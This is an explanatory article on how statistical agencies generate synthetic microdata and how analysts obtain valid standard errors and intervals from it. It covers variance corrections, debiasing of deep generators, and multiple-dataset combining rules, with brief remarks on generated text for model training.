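# What Official Statistics Learned About Valid Inference From Synthetic Data, and What It Means for Training Models

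## What are synthetic data, and why did statistical agencies start making them?

Synthetic data are artificial records drawn from a statistical model, called the generator, that has been fitted to real records. The new records describe no actual person or business, but their averages, spreads and relationships between variables should be close to those in the original data. The statistician Donald Rubin proposed in 1993 that government statistical agencies publish such records in place of confidential ones, and agencies in several countries have since done so. Developers of machine learning models also use synthetic data, mostly for training. When the records are text or images, people often call them generated data.

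Statistical agencies needed to give researchers detailed data while protecting privacy. A published table of average income by region can't show how income varies with schooling among people of the same age. To study that, a researcher needs microdata, a dataset with one row per person, household or business. The statistician Stephen Fienberg called such files fundamental to much social science and public policy, and argued that agencies have a responsibility to provide them. Rubin, in his foreword to Drechsler (2011), *Synthetic Datasets for Statistical Disclosure Control*, gave the example of hospital and pharmacy records, which could show which treatments work best but also threaten the privacy of every patient in them.

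US law bars the Census Bureau from publishing anything that would let a reader identify the data of a particular person or establishment, according to the bureau's *Title 13* page. An employee who discloses protected information faces a fine of up to $5,000, up to five years in prison, or both. The Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* describes a standard process through which researchers can apply to see confidential files, but only those an agency approves get access.

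For everyone else, agencies used to alter the real records slightly before release. They swapped values between records, added random noise, or replaced every income above some ceiling with the ceiling itself. Light alteration became less safe as outsiders gained more data they could match to the released records, and heavy alteration distorts the data too much to be useful. Business data show this difficulty best, because a few firms are so much larger than the rest that the noise needed to disguise them would hide the patterns in the rest of the data. *Synthetic Data*, Reiter's retrospective on the field, describes a Census Bureau database of US business establishments built from tax files, where the law protected even the fact that a business had filed. The Census Bureau and the tax authority were willing to release only a synthetic version to the public.

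### How a generator makes records

Take eight invented people, with three facts about each: region, whether they have a job, and income in thousands. Most early generators worked through the variables one at a time, using an identity from probability theory:

f(x1, x2, x3) = f(x1) f(x2 | x1) f(x3 | x1, x2)

Here f(x1) is the distribution of the first variable, and f(x2 | x1) is the distribution of the second among records that share a given value of the first. The identity is exact, but errors arise when the statistician chooses a model for each factor and estimates it from a limited number of records.

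| Real record | Partially synthetic | Fully synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| urban, job, 41 | urban, job, 38 | urban, no job, 15 |
| urban, job, 35 | urban, job, 44 | rural, job, 29 |
| urban, job, 47 | urban, job, 40 | rural, no job, 9 |
| urban, no job, 12 | urban, no job, 15 | urban, job, 46 |
| rural, job, 30 | rural, job, 25 | urban, job, 39 |
| rural, job, 26 | rural, job, 31 | rural, no job, 16 |
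| rural, no job, 10 | rural, no job, 7 | urban, job, 37 |
| rural, no job, 14 | rural, no job, 13 | urban, job, 43 |

The statistician first fits a model to the real data. Half of the real people are urban. Three of the four urban people have a job, and two of the four rural people do. For income, suppose the statistician uses a bell curve centred on the mean income of people with the same region and job status. Those means are 41 for urban workers, 28 for rural workers, and 12 for people without a job, whichever region they live in. The real incomes have a standard deviation of about 4.7 around those means.

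The computer then drew new records from the fitted model. For the first record in the right-hand column, it drew a region with even odds and got "urban", then a job status with three-to-one odds in favour of a job and got "no job". Finally, it drew an income from the bell curve centred on 12 and got 15. It repeated these three steps for each further record, and no row in that column corresponds to the real person on its left. The middle column comes from the same fitted model, but there the computer kept each person's real region and job status and redrew only the income.

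A production system differs mainly in the models it uses for each step. Reiter writes that for the business database, the Census Bureau used logistic regressions for yes-or-no variables and linear regressions for amounts, fitting them separately for each industry. Later generators replaced the regressions with decision trees, which sort records into groups of similar cases and draw new values from within a group. Some neural networks produce the whole row at once. With all of these methods, any relationship the model leaves out will also be missing from the synthetic records. If the income step above had ignored region, urban and rural workers would have had the same average income in the synthetic data.

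### Full and partial synthesis

The right-hand column of the table is a small example of full synthesis, which Rubin proposed in 1993 in the *Journal of Official Statistics*. In his scheme, an agency draws a new sample of k units from its list of the population and fills in their survey answers using a model fitted to the n real survey records. It does this m times and publishes the m datasets. Most users of the method now skip the population list and generate every variable from the survey data alone, as in the table. *30 Years of Synthetic Data* (Drechsler and Haensch, 2024) points out that this shortcut changes which formulas analysts can use.

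Partial synthesis, the middle column, comes from Roderick Little's *Statistical Analysis of Masked Data* (Little 1993), published in the same journal and the same year. The paper sets out a general theory for data altered to protect confidentiality. It separates the rule that decides which values to hide from the method used to hide them, such as replacing them with draws from a model. In partial synthesis, the agency keeps the people it surveyed in the data and replaces only the sensitive or identifying values, which might be one column for everybody or only the incomes above some threshold.

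Both proposals adapt multiple imputation, Rubin's earlier method for surveys in which some people leave questions blank. A statistician fills each blank several times with random draws from a model, so that the differences between the completed datasets show how uncertain the filled-in values are. Rubin's 1993 proposal treated the answers of everyone outside the survey as blanks to fill in, and Little's variant did the same with the sensitive answers of people inside it.

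Filling in each value several times matters because a single filled-in value looks like an observed one. *Intro substantive*, a manual for the statistical software Stata, warns that analysts who fill gaps only once treat the guesses as known and overstate the precision of their results. Analysts of synthetic data run the same risk, and their files contain far more guesses.

Full synthesis protects people well because it releases no original values, but the quality of the data then depends entirely on the model that generates them, and a good model of several hundred interrelated variables is hard to build. Partial synthesis depends less on the model but protects people less, because it releases some real values.

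Full synthesis does not remove all risk either. Only one urban person in the table has no job, so the generator centred the bell curve for that group on this person's actual income. Reiter gives a starker example with four yes-or-no variables. Only one person in the confidential file answered no to all four, and the generator draws each of the 16 possible combinations as often as it occurs in the real data. When four noes appear in the synthetic file, an outsider knows that such a person exists.

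### What counts as a valid conclusion

Agencies wanted synthetic data to support valid inferences as well as resemble the real data. An inference starts with an estimand, the quantity in the population that an analyst wants to learn, such as a mean or a regression coefficient. An estimate from a sample differs from the estimand by some random amount, and the standard error is the typical size of that difference. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Its coverage is how often, over many repeated samples, such an interval contains the true value.

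A simulation in Reiter (2003), *Inference for Partially Synthetic, Public Use Microdata Sets*, illustrates this. The estimand is the population mean, which is 0, and the population standard deviation is 10. Each sample has n = 100 records, so the standard error is 10/√100 = 1. A sample with a mean of 0.8 gives a 95% interval from about −1.2 to 2.8, which contains the true value, while a sample with a mean of 2.3 gives an interval from about 0.3 to 4.3, which does not. Reiter drew 5,000 samples, and 94.5% of the intervals contained zero. He attributed the small shortfall from 95% to simulation error.

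Reiter then made each sample partially synthetic. He treated every value above 10 as sensitive, about 16 records in 100 in such a population, and replaced those values five times to create m = 5 datasets. When he drew the replacements from the sample's own values above 10 and used a formula suited to partially synthetic data, coverage was again 94.5%. When he drew them from all 100 values, coverage fell to 20.7%.

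The sensitive values average about 15, and replacements from the whole sample average about 0, so replacing 16% of the records lowers the mean by roughly 2.4. The intervals extended only about 1.7 either side of their estimates, and most did not include zero. Each replacement was a plausible value for this population, so someone looking through the file would have had no reason to distrust it.

Inference is valid when intervals contain the true population value as often as their stated confidence level. The confidential sample differs from the population by chance, so an interval computed from synthetic data has to allow for that error as well as any the generator adds. Reiter got his good result under favourable conditions, because he knew how the data were generated and could choose the right pool of replacements. An agency has to work that out from the data it holds.

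The US Federal Reserve Board began replacing risky values in one of its surveys in 1997, but statisticians did not publish the full methods for analysing both kinds of synthetic data until 2003.

### The other line of research

Computer scientists came to synthetic data separately. Drechsler and Haensch describe one proposal that predates Rubin's by years. The method was to estimate the distribution of each variable on its own, draw new values from it, and replace the real values in rank order, so that the largest generated income replaced the largest real one. Few people in the field followed it up, and Drechsler and Haensch suspect that the privacy standards of the time were part of the reason. The best-known standard, k-anonymity, required each record in a released file to look the same as several others on attributes such as age, education and marital status. That makes little sense for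 synthetic records, because a unique combination of attributes need not point to a real person.

Differential privacy, introduced in 2006, sets a strict limit on how much changing any one person's record can affect the results of a procedure. Because a synthetic data generator is a procedure, researchers could now build one that met this formal privacy standard, and papers on differentially private synthetic data soon followed.

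The larger push came in 2014 with generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks improve by training against each other. One produces artificial records, and the other tries to distinguish them from real ones. This method succeeded first with images. Tables proved harder because many categories are rare, correlations are often weak, and the order of the rows carries no information, whereas neighbouring pixels in an image carry a good deal of information about each other.

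Drechsler and Haensch find that this large body of work mainly aimed to provide data for training machine learning models, and rarely aimed at valid statistical inference. One of their examples is a team at the University of Michigan that used synthetic pathology images to make a cancer prediction tool more accurate. The team could judge whether the tool predicted better without computing a standard error. The post *What is Synthetic Data?*, written for readers interested in privacy, similarly describes a synthetic dataset as a stand-in with the format and statistical properties of the original, which one can summarise or train models on as if it were real. Reiter's bad replacements show how much can go wrong when an analyst computes an interval from synthetic data as if they were real.

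### Where generated text belongs

The term "synthetic data" came to cover almost any artificial data as two research communities used it. Kokosi and colleagues (2022) record a usage that includes dummy data, which copy the format of a real file but none of its statistical properties. A 2011 project page on the Statistics Netherlands site used "synthetic" and "simulated" as synonyms.

In July 2026, Turner, Stoel and de Wolf, of the same agency, proposed a narrower definition in *Synthetic Data Terminology in Official Statistics*, a discussion paper that gives their own views and not the agency's policy. They reserve the term "synthetic data" for unit-level data generated from a statistical model estimated on real microdata. This excludes a column of ages that a programmer fills with arbitrary numbers to test a database. It also excludes simulated data, which come from published summaries such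 as means and correlations, and imputed data, such as a survey in which a statistician has filled in the few blank answers.

If a file is based only on summary figures, an agency can check those figures for disclosure by its usual methods, and might as well publish them directly. A model fitted to individual records may contain a great deal of information about individuals, so both the model and its output need a different and more laborious check. People also tend to assume that data labelled "synthetic" can support complex modelling.

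Turner and colleagues classify AI-generated data as a form of full synthesis. They define such data as the output of deep learning, or of algorithms of similar complexity, trained to synthesize data, and explicitly include text and images from generative AI. The classification is reasonable as far as the mechanics go, because a language model writes a passage piece by piece, drawing each piece from a distribution that depends on the pieces before it. This is the same factorisation used for the table of eight people, but carried on for thousands of steps.

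The settings are much less alike. A survey samples a defined population, while it is hard to say what population a collection of web pages represents. Turner and colleagues concentrate on microdata, and Drechsler and Haensch's review excludes text, images and data made to enlarge a training set. Most of what statisticians have established therefore concerns a person who estimates a quantity from a table and reports an interval around it. A training run uses generated data to produce another model, usually without reporting any intervals. Which of the agencies' findings still hold when synthetic data are used to train a model?

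## Why do results from synthetic data look more certain than they are?

The agencies' most basic finding is that ordinary statistical software usually reports too small a standard error when it is run on a synthetic dataset, even if the generator is good. The software leaves out one source of error, and a short calculation gives the missing amount for a mean.

### The missing variance

Suppose an agency has n real records of some quantity with population mean μ and variance σ². It fits a very simple generator, a bell curve centred on the real sample's mean x̄, and draws k synthetic records from it. An analyst who has only the synthetic records computes their mean, ȳ. Its distance from the truth has two parts:

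ȳ − μ = (x̄ − μ) + (ȳ − x̄)

The part x̄ − μ is the sampling error of the real data, with variance σ²/n. It carries over to the synthetic data because the agency had to centre the curve on x̄, as it does not know μ. The part ȳ − x̄ arises because the analyst has only k draws from the curve, and its variance is σ²/k. (Strictly, the curve has the spread of the real sample, which is close to σ when n is large.) The new draws have nothing to do with the luck of the original sample, so the variances add:

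Var(ȳ) = σ²/n + σ²/k = (σ²/k)(1 + k/n)

Software that treats the k records as an ordinary sample reports a variance of σ²/k. The true variance is 1 + k/n times as large, so the true standard error is √(1 + k/n) times as large as the reported one.

The table below applies this to Reiter's simulated population, again with n = 100 real records.

| Synthetic records (k) | Reported standard error | True standard error | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
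|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.16 | 3.32 | 94% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 1.05 | 45% |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 15% |

When k = n, an interval of ±1.96 reported standard errors is only ±1.96/√2 = ±1.39 true standard errors, so it covers the true value 83% of the time if the error is normally distributed. When k = 10n, the interval is only ±0.59 true standard errors, and coverage falls to 45%.

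Increasing the number of synthetic records from 100 to 10,000 makes the reported error ten times smaller. The true error only falls from 1.41 to 1.00, the error of the 100 real records, and more synthetic records can't reduce it further. The earlier sample had a mean of 0.8, and its interval included the true value of zero. Ten thousand synthetic records drawn around 0.8 would typically give an interval of about 0.6 to 1.0, which excludes zero. The analyst would mistake a very precise estimate of x̄ for a precise estimate of μ.

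Adding the synthetic records to the real ones does not help either. With as many synthetic records as real ones (k = n), the mean of the pooled file has a true variance of 1.25σ²/n, which is larger than the σ²/n from the real records alone. The software counts 2n records and reports a variance of 0.5σ²/n, so a nominal 95% interval covers the true mean only about 78% of the time. The subtitle of *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (2026) is "Why Synthetic Data Augmentation to Boost Sample Doesn't Work for Statistical Inference".

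Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin (2026), in *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference*, review methods that pool real and generated records as if all of them were real, and find that these methods typically ignore the uncertainty from the synthesis step. They also write that pooling can raise the effective sample size when the generator is correctly specified and accurately estimated. In the example above, though, pooling loses precision even when the bell curve is exactly the right model. Any gain has to come from something the analyst's estimate did not already draw from the n records, such as a correct assumption built into the generator or other data that its developers trained it on.

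### Correcting the standard error of one dataset

*Practical data synthesis for large samples* (Raab, Nowok and Dibben, 2016) derives a correction that needs only one synthetic dataset. Earlier formulas needed several synthetic copies of the same data, because they estimated part of the error from the differences between the copies. Raab, Nowok and Dibben were working on the UK Longitudinal Studies, which link census samples to records of births, deaths and cancer registrations. Each researcher gets a custom extract, so staff have to synthesise every extract separately, and releasing several synthetic copies of each would add to the disclosure risk.

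If v is the variance that the software reports, the corrected variance is

T = v(1 + k/n)

Since v estimates σ²/k, multiplying it by k/n estimates σ²/n, the sampling variance from the real sample, which the analyst has never seen. In the example with k = n = 100, the interval widens from ±1.96 to ±2.77, and its coverage returns to 95%. The same formula works for regression coefficients and other estimates whose variance shrinks in proportion to the sample size.

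An analyst can use a single synthetic dataset to measure the extra error that synthesis adds, but only if the samples are large and the agency has replaced all the values in the file. The agency may keep some real variables if the analysis is conditional on them, as when a regression predicts a synthetic outcome from real predictors. If other real values remain, the extra error is smaller, and the analyst needs several datasets to measure it.

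The same method of analysis must also suit both the real and the synthetic data. Suppose the real survey sampled whole villages, while the synthetic file imitates a simple random sample of individuals. Neighbours tend to resemble each other, so the real survey was less precise than its size suggests, and v does not include that loss of precision. Raab and colleagues suggest multiplying the k/n term by a published estimate of the loss, but warn that the result may be inaccurate.

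The hardest condition to meet is that the real data came from the model the agency used for synthesis. Raab and colleagues consider this "highly unlikely to be exactly true" outside simulations, and they regard all inference from synthetic data as approximate.

The factor also depends on how the agency runs its generator. In Rubin's scheme, the agency first draws the generator's parameters at random from the range of values that the real data make plausible, then draws records. This adds another σ²/n to the variance, so the factor for a single dataset becomes 1 + 2k/n. When k = n, the factor is 3 instead of 2. Raab and colleagues recommend skipping the extra draw when the same method of analysis suits both datasets, because the draw only adds noise.

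Users of the Longitudinal Studies were expected to develop their code on the synthetic extract and run the final analysis on the real data, not to publish corrected intervals. For that purpose, the uncorrected standard error is more useful when the extract is the same size as the real file (k = n), because it estimates the standard error they will get from the real file.

### Removing the extra variance

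The correction gives the interval the right coverage but does not recover the lost precision. With k = n, the loss is equivalent to discarding half the sample. Awan and Cai (2020), in *One Step to Efficient Synthetic Data*, proved that the same loss occurs in many cases besides the mean of a bell curve. Their theorem concerns parametric models, which have a fixed form and a fixed number of unknown parameters, and efficient estimators, which in large samples have the smallest variance that standard theory allows. If a statistician fits such a model efficiently to n real records and draws n synthetic records from it, the same estimator has twice the variance on the synthetic records as on the real ones.

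Awan and Cai also proved that the synthetic sample as a whole never becomes indistinguishable from a real one, however large n grows. The fitted curve does approach the true one, but all the synthetic records share the shift x̄ − μ, which is always about as large as the chance error in a sample of n, so a test that uses the entire sample can still detect it. They demonstrated this with the Burr distribution, a common model for incomes, using a standard test of whether a sample comes from the true distribution. The test was set to reject 5% of real samples, but it rejected about 15% of the synthetic ones, whether n was 100, 1,000 or 10,000.

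Their remedy is to draw the data twice with the same random seed, the starting number that fixes a computer's sequence of random draws. Suppose the real mean is 0.8 and the first synthetic sample happens to have a mean of 1.5, which is 0.7 too high. The agency moves the generator's parameter the same distance in the other direction:

θ* = 2θ̂(real) − θ̂(synthetic) = 2 × 0.8 − 1.5 = 0.1

It then draws again with the same seed. Every record comes out 0.7 lower, and the new sample has a mean of exactly 0.8. In other models the match is not exact, but the gap is negligible next to the sampling error. The synthetic estimate then has the same large-sample variance as the real one, and when k = n the usual standard error is correct. In the Burr simulation, the test rejected about 5% of the adjusted samples, the same rate as for real ones.

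The adjusted file reveals the real estimate almost exactly. If that estimate is sensitive, Awan and Cai first add enough noise to it to satisfy differential privacy. A more serious limit is that the agency must be able to write down a parametric model that the data follow, which rules out neural networks.

### Why the correction fails for deep generators

In the derivation above, the generator's mean was exactly the mean of the real sample. A neural network does not guarantee such a match. Its training optimises one overall criterion, such as how hard the synthetic rows are to tell from real ones, and developers restrain the network so that it does not memorise the data. A network that does well on that criterion can still put the average age a little too high or too low, by an amount that changes each time someone trains it on a new sample. Statisticians call this gap regularisation bias.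 If its variance is τ², the variance of the synthetic mean becomes roughly

σ²/n + σ²/k + τ²

An analyst with only one synthetic file cannot estimate τ², and larger samples may not solve the problem. An ordinary standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred times more data makes it ten times smaller. If τ shrinks more slowly than that, τ makes up a growing share of the error, and the corrected intervals get worse as the datasets grow.

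Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues (2023), in *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*, found this in a simulation. They invented a disease and simulated patients with five variables: age, disease stage, a biomarker, therapy and death. They drew 200 samples at each of five sizes from 50 to 5,000 patients, trained several generators on every sample, and had each generator produce as many synthetic records as the sample had patients. The statistical generators included Synthpop, a software package developed in the Longitudinal Studies project. The deep-learning generators included CTGAN, a generative adversarial network designed for tables.

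For each estimate they worked out the exponent a at which the standard error shrinks, in proportion to 1/nᵃ. Standard theory assumes 0.5.

| Estimate | Real data | Synthpop | CTGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean age | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Mean biomarker level | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Proportion on therapy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

At an exponent of 0.19, a hundred times more data reduces the error by a factor of only about 2.4. With CTGAN, the uncorrected standard error for mean age was 46% too small at n = 50 and 79% too small at n = 5,000, but the factor √2 accounts for a shortfall of only 29%. In significance tests on mean age, the correction kept false positives near the intended 5% for the statistical generators but not for the deep ones.

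The team then treated the 45,222 complete records in a well-known census dataset as the population. They repeatedly drew samples of 5,000, generated 5,000 synthetic records from each sample, and counted how often the 95% intervals contained the population value. This time they ran CTGAN with its default settings.

| Coverage of 95% intervals | Real data | Synthpop, uncorrected | Synthpop, corrected | CTGAN, uncorrected | CTGAN, corrected |
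|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean age | 95.5% | 83.5% | 95.0% | 12.2% | 13.2% |
| Effect of age on income | 98.0% | 70.5% | 87.0% | 59.4% | 77.2% |

For mean age, Synthpop's uncorrected coverage of 83.5% is almost exactly what the formula predicts, and the correction fixes it. The conditions held because age was the first variable, which Synthpop creates by resampling real values. The correction fell short for income, which Synthpop generated last from all the other variables, some of which came from decision trees instead of parametric models. For CTGAN's mean age, the true standard error was about 16 times the reported one, so multiplying the reported figure by 1.4 made little difference.

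Decruyenaere and colleagues advise anyone who wants to draw inferences to use a parametric generator. Their tables were small, which may not suit deep networks, and they did not test diffusion models or language models. They expect the same problem with those models, because they also optimise a single overall criterion.

### Shifting the data back

When the generator's mean differs from the real sample's mean, the data holder can measure the gap and remove it. *Debiasing Synthetic Data Generated by Deep Generative Models* (2024), a second paper from the same group, develops this idea. For a mean, the data holder trains the generator as usual, then draws a very large sample from it, say a million records, to find the generator's mean almost exactly. The data holder subtracts this mean from the real sample's mean and adds the difference to every synthetic value before release. This removes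 τ², so the factor 1 + k/n works again.

Correcting a regression coefficient takes more work. To correct the estimated effect of a therapy on blood pressure, the data holder first subtracts the generator's coefficient from the one in the real data. For each synthetic patient, the data holder then takes the therapy value (1 or 0), subtracts the average therapy value the generator gives to similar patients, and multiplies the result by the difference in coefficients. Adding this product to the patient's blood pressure corrects the coefficient without changing average blood pressure among similar patients.

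In simulations with 250 samples at each size, the shift raised the exponent for mean age from 0.01 to 0.50 with CTGAN, and from 0.21 to 0.47 with TVAE, another deep generator for tables. An exponent of 0.01 means the error hardly shrank between 50 patients and 5,000. After the shift, intervals for the mean had close to 95% coverage at every sample size. Intervals for the effect of therapy reached that level with TVAE but still fell short with CTGAN. Decruyenaere and colleagues think they fell short because the generator was trained and the gap measured on the same records. The theory calls for separate records, but in preliminary trials the harm from smaller training sets seemed to outweigh the benefit of separation.

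They also tried the method on data from a large stroke trial, where the true difference in the risk of death between patients with and without aspirin was −0.009. With samples of 500 patients, 7 of the first 15 intervals from ordinary synthetic data missed that value, while none of the 15 from the shifted data did. In the census data, a shifted file of a million records gave intervals about as wide as those from the real sample, which is the best the formula allows.

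The method requires the original data, access to the generator, and advance knowledge of the analysis, because each estimate needs its own shift. Its theory does not cover some quantities, such as predictions for individual cases. It also requires the generator to converge to the truth at some minimum rate, and nobody has shown that deep networks do.

An agency that publishes one file for thousands of users cannot anticipate all their questions. *GLM Inference with AI-Generated Synthetic Data Using Misspecified Linear Regression* (Keret and Shojaie, 2025) proposes that the agency publish a small table of summary statistics along with the synthetic data. For every pair of variables, the table gives the sum of their products over the real records. From these sums, users can compute any ordinary linear regression and get exactly the result the real data would give. They cannot compute a logistic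 regression, the usual method for yes-or-no outcomes, from the table.

Keret and Shojaie use one to get the other. On the real records, with outcome y and predictors x, the linear coefficients θ̂ and the logistic coefficients β̂ satisfy

Σ(y − xᵀθ̂)x = 0 and Σ(y − μ(xᵀβ̂))x = 0

where μ here stands for the function that turns a score into a probability. Subtracting one equation from the other eliminates y:

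Σ(xᵀθ̂ − μ(xᵀβ̂))x = 0

The analyst takes θ̂ from the published table, puts the synthetic predictors in place of x, and solves for β. The calculation doesn't use the synthetic outcomes, so the generator doesn't need to capture how the outcome depends on the predictors, which is the hardest part to get right. The standard error then shrinks at the usual rate if the error from using synthetic predictors in this equation also shrinks at that rate. Keret and Shojaie assume that it does and support this with simulations. They consider the table reasonably safe to publish when records far outnumber variables, but warn that it can compromise privacy otherwise.

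Another approach is to estimate the generator's error from its performance on earlier tasks of the same kind. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) describes a way to do this and tests it on public opinion surveys and on AI evaluations graded by a model. The resulting intervals can be trusted only if the generator's errors on the new task resemble its errors on the old ones.

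## How do combining rules measure the uncertainty in several synthetic datasets?

When an agency publishes several synthetic datasets, as Rubin planned, an analyst gets a slightly different answer from each. Combining rules turn these answers, and the differences between them, into one estimate and one standard error. Raghunathan, Reiter and Rubin derived the rule for full synthesis in *Multiple imputation for statistical disclosure limitation* (2003). Reiter derived a different rule for partial synthesis the same year.

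### From m results to one interval

The analyst runs the same analysis on each of the m datasets as if it were an ordinary sample, and notes the estimate qᵢ and the variance uᵢ that the software reports. Three numbers summarise the results:

q̄ = Σqᵢ / m

b = Σ(qᵢ − q̄)² / (m − 1)

ū = Σuᵢ / m

The final estimate is q̄, the mean of the m estimates. The variance of the estimates across datasets is b, and ū is the average of the variances the software reported. All the rules use q̄ but differ in how they compute its variance.

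Suppose five synthetic datasets, each as large as the real one (k = n), give estimates of 10.2, 9.8, 10.5, 9.6 and 10.4, and the average of their estimated variances is ū = 0.07. Then the mean of the estimates is q̄ = 10.1, and the variance between them is b = 0.15.

| How the agency made the data | Variance of q̄ | In the example | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin's full synthesis, with parameters drawn at random | Tf = (1 + 1/m)b − ū | 0.11 | 10.1 ± 2.0 |
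| Partial synthesis | Tp = b/m + ū | 0.10 | 10.1 ± 0.64 |
| All values replaced, with parameters fixed at their estimates | Ts = (k/n + 1/m)ū | 0.084 | 10.1 ± 0.57 |

The three variances are similar, but the first interval is more than three times as wide as the others. Five estimates give only a rough idea of b, and Tf depends heavily on b. To allow for this, the analyst replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with one from a t distribution, which has heavier tails when its degrees of freedom are few. Drechsler and Haensch give the degrees of freedom as

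νf = (m − 1)(1 − ū/((1 + 1/m)b))²

νp = (m − 1)(1 + ū/(b/m))²

In the example, the degrees of freedom are about 1.5 for full synthesis and 44 for partial synthesis, so the multipliers are about 6.1 and 2.0. Ts does not use b, and its multiplier stays at 1.96 for large samples.

### Why one rule subtracts ū and another adds it

Let U be the sampling variance of the estimate from the real data, which is σ²/n for a mean. The analyst needs to know U plus the added error from the agency releasing only m datasets.

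In Rubin's scheme, the agency draws a new parameter value for each dataset from the posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is given the real data. It then draws k records using that value. The parameter values vary around the real estimate with variance U, and each dataset's mean varies around its own parameter value with variance V = σ²/k. The spread b therefore estimates U + V. The software knows only about the second step, so ū estimates V, and the analyst recovers U by subtraction, as b − ū. Averaging m datasets leaves a further error of (U + V)/m, which b/m estimates. The sum is

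(b − ū) + b/m = (1 + 1/m)b − ū = Tf

A partially synthetic file has the size and structure of the real sample, so the reported variance ū estimates U. The spread b comes only from the values the agency redrew, and averaging over the m files reduces its contribution to b/m. Adding the two gives Tp = ū + b/m.

Using the wrong rule can give a negative variance estimate, which is impossible for a true variance. In one of Reiter's simulations, the agency replaced 20 randomly chosen values out of 100, and Tf was negative in all 5,000 runs. His averages imply a b of about 0.35 and a ū of about 1.0, which would make Tf about −0.6. Intervals based on Tp covered the true mean 94.5% of the time, the same as intervals from the real data.

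Analysts who know multiple imputation may reach for the rule for missing answers, which Hu, Akande and Wang (2020), in *Multiple Imputation and Synthetic Data Generation with the R Package NPBayesImputeCat*, set out beside the other two:

Tm = (1 + 1/m)b + ū

In the example, this gives 0.25, more than twice any of the others. The extra b is right for a survey with missing answers, because nobody saw them and no number of filled-in datasets can recover them. An agency that makes partially synthetic data, however, has all the answers and fits its generator to them. In Reiter's simulation, Tm overstated the variance by about 30%, and its intervals covered the truth 96.7% of the time.

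Ts, from Raab and colleagues, can be calculated without b. If the agency has replaced every value and the same method of analysis suits both files, then U is (k/n)V, and the analyst can estimate V with the software's ū. With one dataset, Ts is ū multiplied by the factor 1 + k/n from the previous section.

### Drawn or fixed parameters

Tf works only if the agency draws new parameters for every dataset. If n = k = 100 and the population standard deviation is 10, U and V are both 1. If the agency then generates all five datasets from the same fixed estimate, the variance between their estimates is only V. On average b equals ū, so Tf averages 0.2, although the true variance of q̄ is 1.2.

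Reiter and Kinney (2012) showed that partial synthesis does not need random draws of the model's parameters. Tp uses ū to estimate U, and uses b only to measure how much the estimates from the synthetic datasets differ, whatever the reason. When the parameters are fixed, those estimates differ less, so b is smaller and Tp falls by the right amount.

Statisticians disagree about why the two cases differ. Reiter and Kinney argued that full synthesis creates new people from an imputed population, while partial synthesis keeps the people in the survey. Raab and colleagues reply that Reiter and Kinney's own argument used a sample in which every value was synthetic. They think the draws are necessary only when the real and synthetic data require different methods of analysis. In the earlier example of a survey that sampled whole villages, ū contains no information about U, so the analyst has to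 recover U from b − ū. The algebra above supports Raab and colleagues because it doesn't depend on whether the synthetic people are new.

Most agencies that release fully synthetic data don't use Rubin's population list. Drechsler and Haensch treat the resulting files as partially synthetic files with no real records left, so an analyst can use Tp. If the synthetic file has k records and the real file has a different number, n, the formula becomes (k/n)ū + b/m.

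To choose a rule, an analyst has to know whether any real values remain, whether the agency drew or fixed the parameters, how large n was, and whether the synthetic file keeps the design of the survey. Only the agency's documentation can provide this information, because the files do not show it. In the example, b is about twice ū, which is what drawn parameters would produce on average when k = n. But with five datasets, fixed parameters would still produce a b that large about 7% of the time.

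### Negative variances and the number of datasets

If ū in the example were 0.20 instead of 0.07, Tf would be 1.2 × 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.02. Tf can be negative even when the agency and the analyst have done everything correctly. U + V is always greater than V, but b is a noisy estimate of U + V and can easily be too low when there are few datasets. For normally distributed estimates and k = n, Tf is negative about 20% of the time with five datasets and about 3% of the time with twenty.

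Reiter proposed the usual fix, which is to replace a negative Tf with (k/n)ū, or 0.20 in the example. The replacement is always positive and tends to be too large. Raab and colleagues tested it by estimating regression coefficients in 10,000 simulated surveys with n = 500, k = 1,000 and m = 5. About 11% of the Tf values were negative. After the fix, the variances were 10% too large on average, yet coverage was only about 86% for four of the five coefficients. Discarding the negative cases did no better. The average doesn't show how unstable Tf is. Its own variance was more than 90 times that of the version of Ts for drawn parameters, which had 95% coverage. An analyst who can use Ts or Tp has little reason to use Tf.

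When Tf is the only option, the remedy is to generate more datasets. Drechsler and Haensch report recommendations ranging from 10 to 40, and some illustrations use 100. For partial synthesis, m = 5 is the usual choice because b/m is normally small compared with ū. With Ts and k = n, a second dataset cuts the variance by 25%, but even an unlimited number would cut it by only 50%, because the real sample's error remains.

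Each additional dataset adds to the disclosure risk, so an agency can compromise by synthesising in two stages. It makes only a few versions of the riskiest variables, then several versions of the remaining variables for each of those few. Drechsler and Haensch report that this protected people better than the ordinary method with the same total number of datasets, and that the data were about as useful.

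Agencies often have to handle blank answers too. *Selecting the number of imputed datasets when using multiple imputation* (Reiter, 2008) considers an agency that first fills the blanks m times, then replaces the confidential values r times in each completed file. The analyst receives m × r datasets and needs another combining rule, because the estimates now vary with both the filled-in blanks and the replacement values.

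### What the rules assume

The combining rules measure how far an estimate would vary by chance, but they cannot detect an error that all the datasets share. For example, when Reiter replaced large values with draws from the whole sample, the means of all five datasets were too low, so the differences between them did not reveal the error. If the generator is wrong, q̄ will be centred on the wrong value, however many datasets are released.

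A milder mistake can make the variance estimate wrong without biasing the point estimate. In the simulation with 20 randomly chosen values, drawing the replacements from all 100 records caused no bias because the 20 were typical of the rest, but coverage with Tp fell from 94.5% to 92.6%. Reiter concludes that an agency should fit the generator only to the records whose values it will replace.

The estimates must also be approximately normally distributed, and the reported variances must be similar across datasets. These conditions can fail for rare groups. Räisä, Kaski and colleagues (2022), in *Noise-Aware Statistical Inference with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, found that some of their synthetic census files contained no high-income people of a certain race. A logistic regression on such a file reports an enormous variance for that group's coefficient. Because the rules average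 the variances, one such file can make the combined interval too wide to be useful. The researchers either dropped the extreme results or added a slight penalty on large coefficients to the regression, and the two fixes worked about equally well.

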